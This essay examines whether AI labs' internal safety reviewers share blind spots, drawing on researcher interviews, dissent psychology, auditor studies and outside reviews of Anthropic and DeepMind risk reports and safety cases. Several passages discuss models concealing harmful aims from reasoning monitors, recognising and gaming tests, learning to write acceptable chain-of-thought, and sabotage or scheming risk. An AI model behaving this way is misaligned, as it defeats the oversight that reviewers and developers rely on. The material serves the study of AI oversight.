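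Secrecy can widen the gap between insiders and everyone else. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. During such a delay, employees keep learning from results that outsiders cannot examine. This may make them better informed, but they discuss those results mainly with each other.

### Twenty-five interviews

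The most direct evidence on what lab staff believe comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). They interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, which they defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four had left such labs, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews were mainly about AI systems that do AI research and the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI designs a better one until the process no longer needs people.

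The interviewees agreed to a surprising extent. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. They disagreed about how difficult this self-improvement would be to achieve. Researchers at the labs mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that only new ideas would overcome. Interviewees generally said their colleagues shared their views.

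They described two different research cultures. Everyone at the labs reported regular internal discussion of AI improving itself, and one researcher said leaders raised the worries themselves and "encourage us to think about them". Academics had often given the subject little thought. One said anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor called skepticism "a cultural thing in academia", where failing to criticize suggests you don't know enough. Universities evidently have pressures to conform as well, but toward skepticism.

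Lab researchers also mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia to join frontier labs. This is the attraction step of Schneider's theory, described by people who had been through it. More skeptical interviewees explained the labs' confidence differently, saying that companies dependent on investors have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do.

The four former lab researchers had mixed views about the path to automated research. Doubters may have been more likely to leave, or people's views may have changed once they stopped hearing the same discussions every day. With only four people, the mix could also be due to chance. Interviews conducted at a single time cannot separate what people believed when they joined from what they learned afterwards.

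The study has other limits, several of which Field and colleagues acknowledge. The sample was not random. They found seven interviewees through publications, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from MATS, which funded the research. To widen the range of opinion, they asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. But 157 people they invited did not take part, and may have found the subject less interesting or less plausible. Only the first author identified the themes in the transcripts, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have found the same ones. The team had Claude sort the interviewees' positions for the charts comparing labs with academia, although Claude's developer is one of those labs.

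The interviews were also about the future of AI research and did not cover how anyone reviews a safety claim. They support the idea that researchers at a lab tend to share beliefs about where AI is going. They don't show that its internal reviewers share beliefs about where a particular safety argument might fail, but this is plausible, since the reviewers join through similar routes and take part in the same discussions.

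### When agreement comes from experience

Lab staff may agree because they are right. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that insiders remember both what AI could do two and four years earlier and the arguments against further progress, which "just turned out to be false". On this account, the shared belief is common knowledge, and hiring someone who rejects it would add a reviewer who is wrong.

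The objection is strong. By October 2026 METR was examining how much AI had sped up research inside Anthropic, a subject many of the academics had thought little about a year earlier. A reviewer who still believed AI couldn't contribute to research would be a poor judge of that company's risks.

The skeptics that lab staff remember were mostly wrong about capabilities, and such mistakes become obvious within a few years. Staff learn much less from experience about whether a model hides its aims, because a model that hides them well looks as cooperative as one with nothing to hide. Staff who have seen critics get capabilities wrong may come to expect little from critics who warn about hidden aims, even if these are different people with different arguments.

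People who found the skeptics persuasive were presumably less likely to join a lab, so the insiders who remember the debate may largely be people who never found the skeptics' arguments convincing. Reviewers who share a belief can all miss the same exceptions to it, even if the belief is usually right.

### Critics who are paid to disagree

A lab could reply that its internal reviewers' private beliefs don't matter because their job is to criticize. Psychologists have tested a similar claim by comparing devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against a group, with people who argue against it because they disagree.

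The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two such experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four considered how much to award in a personal injury case. They communicated only by computer, so the researchers could control every message. All the real participants favored a low award. Some then read arguments for a high award from someone who seemed to believe them, and others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. When the participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced sincere dissent had considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position.

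Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate is more effective when the group knows the advocate's own opinion. Groups discussed a management problem, and the participants then proposed solutions. In one version the group didn't know the advocate's opinion, in another they knew the advocate agreed with the majority, and in a third they knew the advocate believed the assigned argument. A sincere dissenter who made the same argument without being asked led to more and better solutions than any of these advocates, including the one who believed the argument.

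In experiments published in 2000 and 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had groups make a preliminary decision, such as which of two countries to invest in, and then choose from a list of expert articles whose summaries showed which side each one took. Groups whose members had all preferred the same option mostly asked for articles that supported it. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), reviewing their research on such groups, report that a devil's advocate reduced this bias, but less than real disagreement among the members did.

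An assigned critic is better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people without one. The role may also work well alongside real disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. They became less inclined to persist with a losing choice when members had started with different preferences and one member also played devil's advocate.

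A review also depends on how the team under review prepares for criticism. Kerschreiter and colleagues told some like-minded groups that they would have to refute counterarguments in a debate, and others that they would only have to justify their decision. Among 41 groups of students, those expecting a debate chose slightly more opposing articles than supporting ones, while the others strongly preferred supporting articles. Among 44 groups of trainee naval sergeants considering the future of the German army, expecting a debate made no difference, and groups asked for an average of 2.3 supporting articles and 0.9 opposing ones. A further experiment traced the difference between students and sergeants to confidence. Moderately confident groups adapted their reading to the task, but highly confident groups preferred supporting articles whatever they expected to do next. A lab team that is very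 sure of its safety argument may therefore prepare for an internal review without looking hard for evidence against it.

These experiments only partly resemble the work of a standing team such as Hubinger's at Anthropic, because the participants did brief exercises, while the team's members can spend months on a single objection. Nemeth has said that spending several days writing a serious case against a decision is "like a clone of authentic dissent", as Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* reports. Internal reviewers can also produce evidence that doesn't depend on their sincerity. If they train a model whose hidden behavior survives safety training, colleagues can check the result whether or not the reviewers expected it.

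When an objection rests on judgment, a stress-testing team's official role may make it less persuasive. Colleagues who know that the team's job is to object can dismiss a sincere warning as routine, much as participants in the second experiment were less affected by an advocate who believed the argument.

Nemeth's experiments also gave the advocate a script, so they could not test how well an assigned critic chooses what to attack. Internal reviewers have to write their own arguments. A mandate gives them the time and permission to criticize any part of the company's strategy, but they still decide which parts look doubtful using beliefs they may share with the people who designed it.

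## How employer identity affects what a critic looks for and says

Employer identity, which psychologists call organizational identification, can affect even internal reviewers with unusual beliefs about AI risk. Ashforth and Mael (1989), in *Social identity theory and the organization*, defined it as a perception of oneness with a group. Their 1992 questionnaire includes a question about whether criticism of one's organization feels like a personal insult.

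Ashforth and Mael argued that people identify more readily with a distinctive and prestigious group, especially when they are conscious of rival groups. The leading AI labs fit this description well. In *Back to the Future*, a reassessment 35 years later, the two wrote that they would now put less weight on how members think and more on how membership feels.

A reviewer who identifies with the lab could find a fault hard to accept because it reflects badly on "us", even if they own no shares, have a secure job and don't share the team's priors. Reviewers may also play down a fault because they own shares or fear dismissal, or overlook it because they do share those priors.

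In a real company, fear and identification with the employer are difficult to separate as motives for holding back criticism. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni worry that their dismissal from OpenAI has made former colleagues afraid to speak. If those colleagues now raise fewer objections, fear could explain it without any increase in their attachment to the company.

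### Four reviewers and one clue

The earlier example of an odd test result can show the effect of the employer separately from the effect of belief. The result was ten times more likely if the model had a hidden fault, and reviewers investigated any fault they considered more than 25% likely. Suppose employees who identify with the lab are quicker to accept innocent explanations, so they treat the result as only twice as likely if there is a fault, while outsiders treat it as ten times more likely.

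| Reviewer | Probability of a fault before the clue | Probability after the clue | Investigates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who shares the team's prior | 1% | 2% | No |
| Employee with a different prior | 10% | 18% | No |
| Outsider who shares the team's prior | 1% | 9% | No |
| Outsider with a different prior | 10% | 53% | Yes |

In this example, hiring someone with different beliefs doesn't help if attachment to the company cancels the difference. Sending the evidence to a like-minded outsider doesn't help either. The numbers are invented, though, and a milder bias would do less harm. If the employee with the 10% prior treated the clue as four times as likely with the fault as without it, the probability would rise to 31%, and the employee would still investigate.

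To measure the employer's effect, researchers would have to compare people who hold the same beliefs but work for different organizations. Comparing a lab's reviewers with its critics at universities would mix the employer's effect with the effect of differing beliefs.

### Where attachment could change a review

A reviewer's attachment to the company could affect a review before it starts. With three months to work, the reviewer might choose a question whose answer would improve the company's plan over one that might show the plan can't work. Both are legitimate criticism, and the reviewer may sincerely think the first is more useful.

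Once results come in, the reviewer has to decide how much evidence is enough. Someone who hopes the company is right might rerun an experiment that found sabotage, to rule out a mistake, but accept one that found none. Each extra check is sensible by itself, but a reviewer who rechecks only the bad results will end up discarding more of them than of the good ones.

Reviewers also choose how to word their findings. If a model sabotaged three tasks out of a thousand, a reviewer could report "rare anomalies" or say that the model is capable of sabotage. If the chief executive decides to go ahead anyway, the reviewer has to choose whether to keep objecting. At Anthropic, the board sees the internal feedback regardless, but critics still choose how forcefully to write it.

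The early effects, on which questions a critic asks, are the hardest to detect. Anyone with the data can check it against a softened summary, but no such check is possible for a question that nobody asked.

### The moral cost of a delay

A lab's mission narrative is its account of why it exists and why the world is better off if it builds advanced AI. In one common version, somebody will build very powerful AI soon, so a careful company should be among the leaders. An employee who believes this may think that a finding that delays the company could let a less careful rival get ahead, as well as cost the company money.

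This belief can change a reviewer's decision without changing how the reviewer reads the evidence. If missing a real fault is three times as bad as investigating a false alarm, the reviewer should investigate when the probability of a fault is above 25%. If the danger from rivals makes a false alarm four times as bad as before, that threshold rises to 57%. Even the outsider in the table, who put the probability of a fault at 53%, would then not investigate the clue.

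Outsiders who believe the narrative would face the same calculation, so part of its effect is due to shared priors. Employees have more invested in it because it also explains why their own work is worthwhile. But the mission can also make reviewers more critical. If they think the company exists to make AI safe, missing a fault is a failure of the mission, and treating missed faults as more serious lowers the threshold again.

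Research on auditors offers a rough parallel. In a survey of 198 auditors in Sweden, co-written by Neidermeyer (2017), auditors were less objective about a client the more they saw its leaders as "transformational", meaning able to inspire people with a vision. Identification with the client explained only part of this relationship, so an inspiring leader may influence reviewers who don't feel they belong to the company.

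### What auditors do when they feel close to a company

Like a lab's internal reviewers, auditors judge claims made by people who would prefer a favorable answer. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) surveyed 252 practicing auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the client's preferred position. More experienced auditors, and those who identified more with their profession, were less likely to. *Auditors' identification with their clients* (Svanberg and Öhman, 2015) found support for the same theory among 141 auditors in Sweden who worked outside the four largest accounting firms.

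Attachment to a client may also affect how hard auditors press a point. In *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, 152 experienced Swedish audit partners chose tactics for a hypothetical negotiation with their largest client. The more they identified with that client, the more likely they were to choose opening by conceding or compromising.

Surveys like these don't show whether closeness to a client causes auditors to agree with it, since auditors may come to feel close to a client because they often agree with it. They also don't show that every kind of attachment is harmful. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle distinguished identifying with a client from being committed to it and found that the two had opposite effects on objectivity.

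Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether affiliation affects auditors' judgments by assigning the affiliation themselves. They gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US firms five accounting cases that the rules didn't clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time on average, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations also favored the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

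Nobody's pay or job depended on the answers, so money and fear are unlikely to explain the result. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But because the cases had no clear right answer, the experiment can't show whether one group was too lenient or the other too strict. Participants also only read a sentence about who had hired them, which is very different from working somewhere for years.

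In a second experiment, 112 people played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. The agents reviewed their own side's valuation in public, then privately gave the experimenter their own valuation, earning a bonus if it was close to impartial experts' estimate. Their role biased their private valuations too, and Moore and colleagues concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments. If the same is true at an AI lab, asking reviewers for their honest opinion in confidence won't remove the bias, because they sincerely hold the biased view.

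### When the auditor is an employee

The auditors in those studies worked for outside firms. Burt (2014), in *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors*, tested 83 internal auditors, who check their own employer. Each rated the severity of four weaknesses in a company's financial controls on a seven-point scale. About half imagined the weaknesses were in their own company, and the rest imagined they were in a division their company had just acquired. Before rating them, some read their profession's code of ethics and others read an unrelated news article.

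| Company with the weaknesses | After the news article | After the code of ethics |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own company | −0.27 | +0.33 |
| A newly acquired division | +0.03 | −0.08 |

The figures are average ratings relative to the overall average, so a negative number means a milder judgment. A comparison group of 34 external auditors averaged −0.01. Auditors judged their own company about 0.3 points more mildly than the acquired division after the news article, and about 0.4 points more harshly after the code of ethics.

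The evidence for leniency is weak. Its one-sided p-value was 0.042, above the study's corrected threshold of 0.025. The p-value for harsher judgments after the code was 0.007, well below the threshold. The auditors also felt almost equally close to the company in the two scenarios, with averages of 4.6 and 4.3 out of 7. Familiarity with their own company might explain some of the difference that Burt attributed to identity.

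The effect of the code fits Bamber and Iyer's finding about professional identification. Reviewers who identify with a profession have a second group to be loyal to, one whose standards don't depend on their employer. Safety review at AI labs is too new to be as established a profession as auditing. A lab could write a code for its reviewers, but the reminder would then come from the organization they are supposed to judge.

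An insider may judge a little more mildly but may also hear about more problems. In another experiment, Burt asked 85 employees of various companies whether they would report control weaknesses to an auditor. They were more willing to tell an internal auditor than an external one, mainly when the weakness was severe.

The evidence is mixed on whether internal auditors are more lenient than external ones. Burt cites a 2012 experiment by Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell in which internal auditors judged a weakness more strictly. A 2011 study of company records by Bedard and Graham found the opposite.

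A later study also counts against a simple link between employment and leniency. In *Management's Reporting Motives and the Leniency of Auditors' Internal Control Evaluations*, Commerford, Mullis and Stefaniak (2023) compared external auditors, in-house internal auditors and internal auditors supplied by outside firms. The in-house and outsourced auditors identified with the company to a similar degree, yet the outsourced ones were more lenient. External auditors were more lenient when management's motives seemed less selfish, but the researchers found no evidence that those motives influenced the in-house auditors.

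The level of identification therefore can't explain why the outsourced auditors were more lenient. They may have wanted to keep the contract, or the in-house auditors may have cared more about weaknesses they would have to deal with themselves. A reviewer with an outside employer isn't necessarily stricter.

### When loyal members object

The psychologist Dominic Packer's normative conflict model, proposed in 2008, helps explain these conflicting results. It distinguishes dissent, in which members challenge a group's norms to change them, from disengagement, in which they distance themselves from the group. Packer predicted that strongly identified members would dissent when they thought a norm was harming the group. Members who care less about the group have less reason to do so.

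*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) tested the model in four studies. When people recalled past disagreements within their groups, strongly identified members said they had spoken up for the group's sake. In two experiments, strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals.

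An external auditor who identifies with a client may want to protect it from a bad report, while an internal auditor who identifies with the company may think an unfixed weakness is the greater threat. Identification could then make the external auditor more lenient and the internal auditor stricter. By the same reasoning, a reviewer at an AI lab may be lenient or strict depending largely on whether the fault or the report of it seems more likely to hurt the company.

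Whether reviewers see silence about a possible fault as harmful depends on their priors. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a model hides its aims has little reason to see silence about it as harmful. Loyalty can give reviewers the courage to report faults they already take seriously, but it doesn't draw their attention to faults they consider far-fetched.

Loyal dissenters may also choose objections that their colleagues can tolerate. In *Social Identity and Dissent*, a set of experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis, people who identified strongly with their side were more willing to depart from its norms when doing so also meant opposing the other side's norms. Participants punished dissent more severely when it moved toward the other side, and those who identified strongly with their own side were especially severe. Reviewers at an AI lab might likewise find it easier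 to argue that the company should follow its own safety commitments more closely than to agree with activists who want it closed.

### A petition that employers supported

The petition "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, was a public test of loyal dissent at the labs. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. A day later it had 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Korbak and colleagues put the number of signers from OpenAI at 394 in their letter. Wang signed the petition and, according to the letter, coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular.

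The hundreds of employees who publicly warned about their own industry in a petition weren't defying their employers, though their warning looks like the behavior Packer's model predicts. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the petition's language. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and the signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The petition asked for the means to slow down later and didn't ask any company to slow down now.

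The signing rates are also weak evidence of how strongly employees identify with their employers. On the first evening, signers made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to estimates based on LinkedIn headcounts and quoted by thezvi. Anthropic's higher share might reflect greater loyalty, its founders' example or the hiring of people who were already worried about AI. Nobody measured whether signers identified with their employers more strongly than their colleagues did.

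akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signature list that evening. Of its 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous. Nearly a quarter therefore withheld their names from a statement that senior executives had signed, although they may have been more worried about public attention than about their managers. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing team, signed under his own name. So did Erik Jenner, who had doubted that Hubinger's team would challenge the company's core beliefs. A statement that both of them could sign, along with Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't reveal much about disagreements over the company's strategy.

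Some signers went further in their comments. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for misaligned models, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. That is a drastic position for an employee to take in public. But Carroll was describing a danger created by competition among companies and countries, and someone can believe in that danger while thinking their own employer is behaving as well as the competition allows.

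A letter from February 2026 is a better test, because its signers opposed decisions their own employers might make. They demanded that the companies refuse Pentagon contracts that would enable mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, 93 OpenAI employees and 573 Google employees signed. The OpenAI count was about a quarter of the company's later total for the petition, which might suggest that people prefer to sign what their employer supports, but the Google count was almost three times the 199 counted for the petition on its first evening. The subject evidently matters too. Neither the letter nor the petition required anyone to find a fault in a colleague's safety argument.

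### Loyalty to the mission against the company

Employees who identify with a lab's mission can use it to criticize the lab. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives" and called the company "much more than a job". They were proud of its culture and said they had been able to disagree openly there. They also asked the company to give outside auditors continued access and to stop making its models' reasoning harder to monitor, and they urged former colleagues to hold it to its mission.

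This is the kind of dissent Packer described, from people who say they cared a great deal about the organization. However, they wrote the letter after their dismissal to persuade bodies inside OpenAI, and loyal language would have helped whatever they felt. Their requests would significantly constrain the company, but they didn't question whether it should be building such powerful systems at all.

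Fortune reports that twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying its original mission. Identifying with the mission may have given people like these a reason to oppose the company. But an employee who sees the company and its mission as the same thing may hear criticism of the company as criticism of the mission.

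People who lose faith in a lab may leave rather than protest. Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 of roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the departures were not coordinated but were "people sort of individually giving up". In Packer's terms, that is closer to disengagement than dissent. Some who leave become outside critics, but they can no longer object when a team at the company presents its next safety argument.

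## Comparing what internal and outside reviewers find

If people with similar training and beliefs miss the same faults, outsiders who read a lab's safety documents should find problems that its internal reviewers leave out. The ideal test would compare separate reviews of the same document by an insider and an outsider. Labs seldom publish internal reviews, so there are few chances to make this comparison.

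### Two reviews of one report

In October 2025, Anthropic published an internal and an outside review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report was a trial run of the safety argument the company expected to need for more capable models. It concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR reviewed it from outside. Both teams saw unpublished evidence.

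The internal and outside reviewers both accepted the conclusion, and according to Bowman and colleagues, both also doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, so a reviewer could reject several of the company's arguments and still think the model incapable of serious sabotage. The reviewers' objections are therefore more informative than their agreement, which isn't a sign of a shared blind spot.

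An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, meaning objections that made a claim less certain without overturning the conclusion. The published version lists nine minor issues and three significant ones. Some of these are new, so more than half of the original issues no longer appear, many of them because Anthropic revised its report.

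Two of the remaining significant issues concern what a model can hide. Anthropic had argued that a model with harmful aims would have to reason about them in writing, where monitors could catch it. METR thought a model might learn to pursue such aims without writing them down. METR also thought Opus 4 might recognize tests and behave better in them, which would weaken the alignment assessment, Anthropic's investigation of whether the model had harmful tendencies. Reviewers who share the same priors could easily miss faults like these. The other significant issue was a more ordinary omission, since Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data.

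METR's most useful contribution may have been a follow-up question. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, similar to one it had used when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5. One item concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalizes what a model writes there, the model may learn to write something more acceptable without changing what it does. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

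METR could find this mistake without unusual beliefs about AI because it habitually asked for the basis of an answer and the company was willing to check. The problem also persisted. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's August 2026 report, which disclosed that the written reasoning of several later models had accidentally influenced their training. This affected about 5% of one model's training episodes. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more such leaks after believing that almost all were fixed.

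The number of points that the two 2025 reviews share doesn't reliably measure how alike the reviewers think, because METR received a draft of the internal review shortly after starting its own. METR may have taken a shared point from Ziegler and Hubinger, or left a point out because it thought they had covered it. Both teams also worked with the report's writers through several rounds of revision. This probably improved the report, but it means we can't tell from the reviews what each team would have found alone.

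METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again accepted the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. This time it also noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected that similar behavior remained undiscovered. This is a clearer case of outsiders noticing something the company's own checks had missed. However, the alignment assessment tests the model, so the case doesn't show that internal reviewers of the report missed the same thing.

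### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic published its first risk report under the new version of its policy. One section covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development in fields where rapid progress might be dangerous. The company rated this risk very low. Most of its tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

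METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, whose most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if every respondent had chosen "unlikely", the result would have been compatible with a risk far above "very low".

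Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them again and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Contacting only the people with worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. If some of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard.

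One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15 had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It prepared a second version of its review assuming Anthropic would make this correction.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees learned from the title and opening that the company would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor issue.

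METR also questioned the reasoning from the survey to the conclusion. Even if AI can't replace researchers entirely, it might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people choose the direction. METR thought this could speed up progress enormously and create the dangers Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

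METR still agreed that the risk was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This kind of agreement is worth more than a reviewer's approval of the company's argument, because it rests partly on evidence the company did not select, and a mistake in the survey would not have affected METR's tests.

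An insider could have found most of these faults. Anyone who has designed a questionnaire, for example, could see that the answers were too coarse. But METR's general distrust of the survey came from running randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, which had left METR skeptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. A reviewer without that experience might have found 16 expert opinions more convincing.

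Anthropic's internal reviewers may have raised the same objections and failed to persuade the people who wrote the report. The company gave METR an internal review of the report as part of a confidential document. An outsider can see that a weak argument got through Anthropic's process, but not whether the reviewers missed the weakness or their colleagues decided to publish anyway. More varied reviewers would help if the reviewers missed the weakness, but if their colleagues overruled them, they would need more authority.

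### Six outsiders and a premise about people

METR's staff study the same kinds of danger as the labs' own safety researchers. Reviewers from another discipline may find different faults. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applied methods from system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The six reviewers also had experience in machine learning, AI evaluation and governance. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

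Google DeepMind's safety case argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It had two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

DeepMind compared AI systems with employees to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. It claimed that people under default oversight cannot cause such harm, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled people. The safety case labeled the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph, with no formal threat model or worked examples. The paragraph asserted that oversight had historically stopped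 all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. Barrett and colleagues considered this an intuitive analogy without substantial evidence.

They then looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change went through a privileged channel, and the normal controls failed to stop it even though no stealth was involved.

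The examples are not conclusive. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half that. Both events were also accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with deliberate action. But a saboteur could submit the same kind of faulty update and later call it an honest mistake, which would not take exceptional stealth. The CrowdStrike case therefore gives a real reason to doubt the premise. Google's controls might have stopped such a change, but the safety case did not describe them in enough detail for anyone to judge.

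The safety case cited "expert consensus" for its claim that a model would need situational awareness. The reviewers traced this to two sources, a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. They concluded that these supported at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. Cotra's essay appeared on LessWrong, the forum Hubinger also used. Two works from a small research community are weak evidence of a consensus, especially if researchers in that community learned the idea from each other.

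Other objections were more typical of safety engineering. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the assessed system included the language model's tools and long-term memory. They argued that product tests can't justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the surrounding organization and procedures, which is normally part of the case for safety in aviation and medical devices.

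METR asked mainly what a model might be able to conceal, while Barrett and colleagues asked more about the system's users and how its surroundings could fail. Both groups doubted that tests could rule out a model that behaves differently when tested. The contrast fits the idea that reviewers' training shapes what they notice, but the groups read different documents from different companies. Giving both groups the same safety case would test that idea much better.

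DeepMind's own researchers had listed several ways their argument about human oversight could fail, and Barrett and colleagues built on that list. The six reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so they could compare their objections only with the doubts the company had published. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case for a real deployment decision or written it as exploratory research. They judged the safety case by the standards of a deployment decision, and some of its gaps would matter less in a research paper.

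### A gap in the February report

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, corrected the February one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate the company's models. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but still raised its assessment of the risk as of February from very low to low.

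The February report did not consider these platforms as a possible source of risk, so a reviewer could have checked every safeguard it described without discovering the problem. METR reviewed the sections on sabotage and automated research, not those on chemical and biological weapons, so it can't be said to have missed the problem. Another outside reviewer, MCNAIR, has since reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It encouraged the company to work with third parties on new tests and to conduct independent risk assessments.

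METR and Claude each reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the report. Anthropic gave Claude access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew.

Claude's review took 24 minutes and made three main criticisms: one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and the company had completely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. A reviewer with this much access can find places where a report departs from the company's records. Comparing the report with the records doesn't depend much on the reviewer's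 priors, but it can't reveal a problem that the records don't contain.

Anthropic sensibly concluded from the gap in its filters that other, similar problems were more likely to exist than it had thought, though it is harder to determine how many there are.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the marked fish probably make up about a quarter of the population. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults a program contains. For two reviewers, A and B:

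Estimated total = (faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both

If B found 80% of the faults that A found, the formula assumes that B also found 80% of the faults A missed. This is reasonable only if B is no more likely to find a fault that A found than one that A missed, which is not true of like-minded reviewers.

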